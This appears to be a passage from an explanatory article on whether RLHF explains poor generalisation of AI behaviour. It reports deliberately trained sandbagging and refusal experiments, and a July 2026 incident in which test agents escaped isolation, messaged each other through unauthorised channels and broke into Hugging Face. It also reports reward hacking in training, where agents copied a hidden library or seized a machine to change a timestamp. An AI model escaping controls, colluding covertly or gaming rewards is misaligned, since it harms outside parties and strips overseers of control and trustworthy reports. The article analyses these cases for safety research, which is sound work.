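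Two larger versions of the experiment more closely resemble the feared failure in deployment. In one, a model trained on any three of six types of task learned to refuse the other three. In the other, each task was labelled with a year. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining this model on recent tasks would therefore always find it underperforming on the next year's tasks.

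The researchers deliberately trained in all of this behaviour, and they don't expect natural failures to look much like it. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a condition of this kind that is already present, but not that models acquire one by themselves, let alone that RLHF gives them one.

Developers might still catch such a model if they could infer its motives from its behaviour. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) ran agents based on language models through 17,400 episodes with 36 behavioural profiles, and could infer an agent's motivation from its actions with 98–100% accuracy. Beliefs were harder to infer, because the same action can follow from several of them. But these agents' motivations showed up directly in their actions, while a model that behaves well throughout training gives an observer nothing to distinguish it from one that always behaves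 well.

### What belongs to RLHF in particular

Very little of this is specific to RLHF. Brown and Young's agents and the Alice and Bob model learned from rewards that a program could calculate, as in RLVR. *Conditional misalignment* studied fine-tuning. The underdetermination argument also applies to SFT, whose loss likewise covers only the training prompts, and to RLAIF, which changes the judge but can keep the same prompts. None of these experiments compared RLHF with another method trained on the same prompts.

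One practical disadvantage of RLHF is that human feedback is likely to be plentiful for conversations but scarce for long tasks. A person can rate a short answer in a few minutes, but judging several days of an agent's work takes far longer. RLAIF can cover more situations for the same money, and RLVR can cover long tasks if a program can check the result. Misled raters are a separate problem, because they make the reward wrong even on the prompts they rated.

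### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, got round their isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an outside evaluation organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and published its account as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

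The two published reports don't support citing this attack as a failure of RLHF. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model operating with reduced safeguards. These shares alone don't show which model's agents were more likely to join in, since that also depends on how many agents ran on each model in total.

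OpenAI's technical report describes some of the behaviour that training had rewarded. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site's interface didn't allow. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Such probing became more common over at least one of the research model's training runs.

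In rare cases, agents had also learned to pass messages through improvised channels. OpenAI believes this generalised from training with an official collaboration tool. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

Much of the bad behaviour in this incident had already happened in training, where it earned rewards, and OpenAI discovered its extent by going back through the records. So the incident isn't a clear case of good behaviour in training that broke down elsewhere. The rewards OpenAI describes also seem to have come from a program rather than from human preferences, since matching a hidden library is the sort of thing a program checks. That would make this a failure of RLVR.

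The test itself contributed to the incident. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before. The models' software and instructions also mattered. In a test OpenAI devised after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and system prompt.

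Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR, which had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. If investigators with that much evidence can disagree about a motive, behaviour in training alone will seldom be enough to establish it.

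Before blaming RLHF for the incident, a critic would need to know whether a reward model trained on human comparisons had rewarded any of this behaviour. The critic would also need to test copies of the model from before and after RLHF on the same impossible tasks, with the same instructions. Repeating the training with the faulty tasks repaired would show how much those tasks had contributed.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet trace how the behaviour arose in training. METR's investigation did not cover that question, and OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from METR's report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned fixes deal with the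 cause.

OpenAI plans, among other fixes, to use reward models for alignment throughout reinforcement learning, to discourage unsafe behaviour as it appears. This would be a form of RLHF if humans label the examples, or RLAIF if an AI does. OpenAI is therefore proposing more learned feedback to fix a failure that critics might blame on learned feedback, although a policy can over-optimise these reward models like any others.

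### How well RLHF generalises in practice

A defender of RLHF can accept that many policies fit the feedback and still expect the method to work in most new situations, because training doesn't choose among those policies at random. Brown and Young's results support this in a small setting. A model with only a few parameters predicted their agents' preferences from the agents' training history, even for types of pipeline it hadn't been fitted to.

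Some evidence from language models also suggests that good behaviour can carry over to new conditions. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF summarisers still outperformed the SFT ones on unfamiliar text. Lopez-Sola and colleagues' models became safer after long conversations with themselves, which are unlike most post-training. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that models can follow instructions to stay within bounds even on tasks that encourage overstepping them. Only the summarisation result isolates the effect of RLHF, while the other two show that the effects of post-training as a whole can carry over.

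These results are also averages over situations that somebody thought to test, and a good average can include rare, serious failures. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were probably no more than a few per cent of them. Developers also can't safely test some situations, such as giving a model a real chance to seize control of a company's servers to see whether it would. For those situations, they have to rely on limiting what the model can do, whichever method they used to train it.
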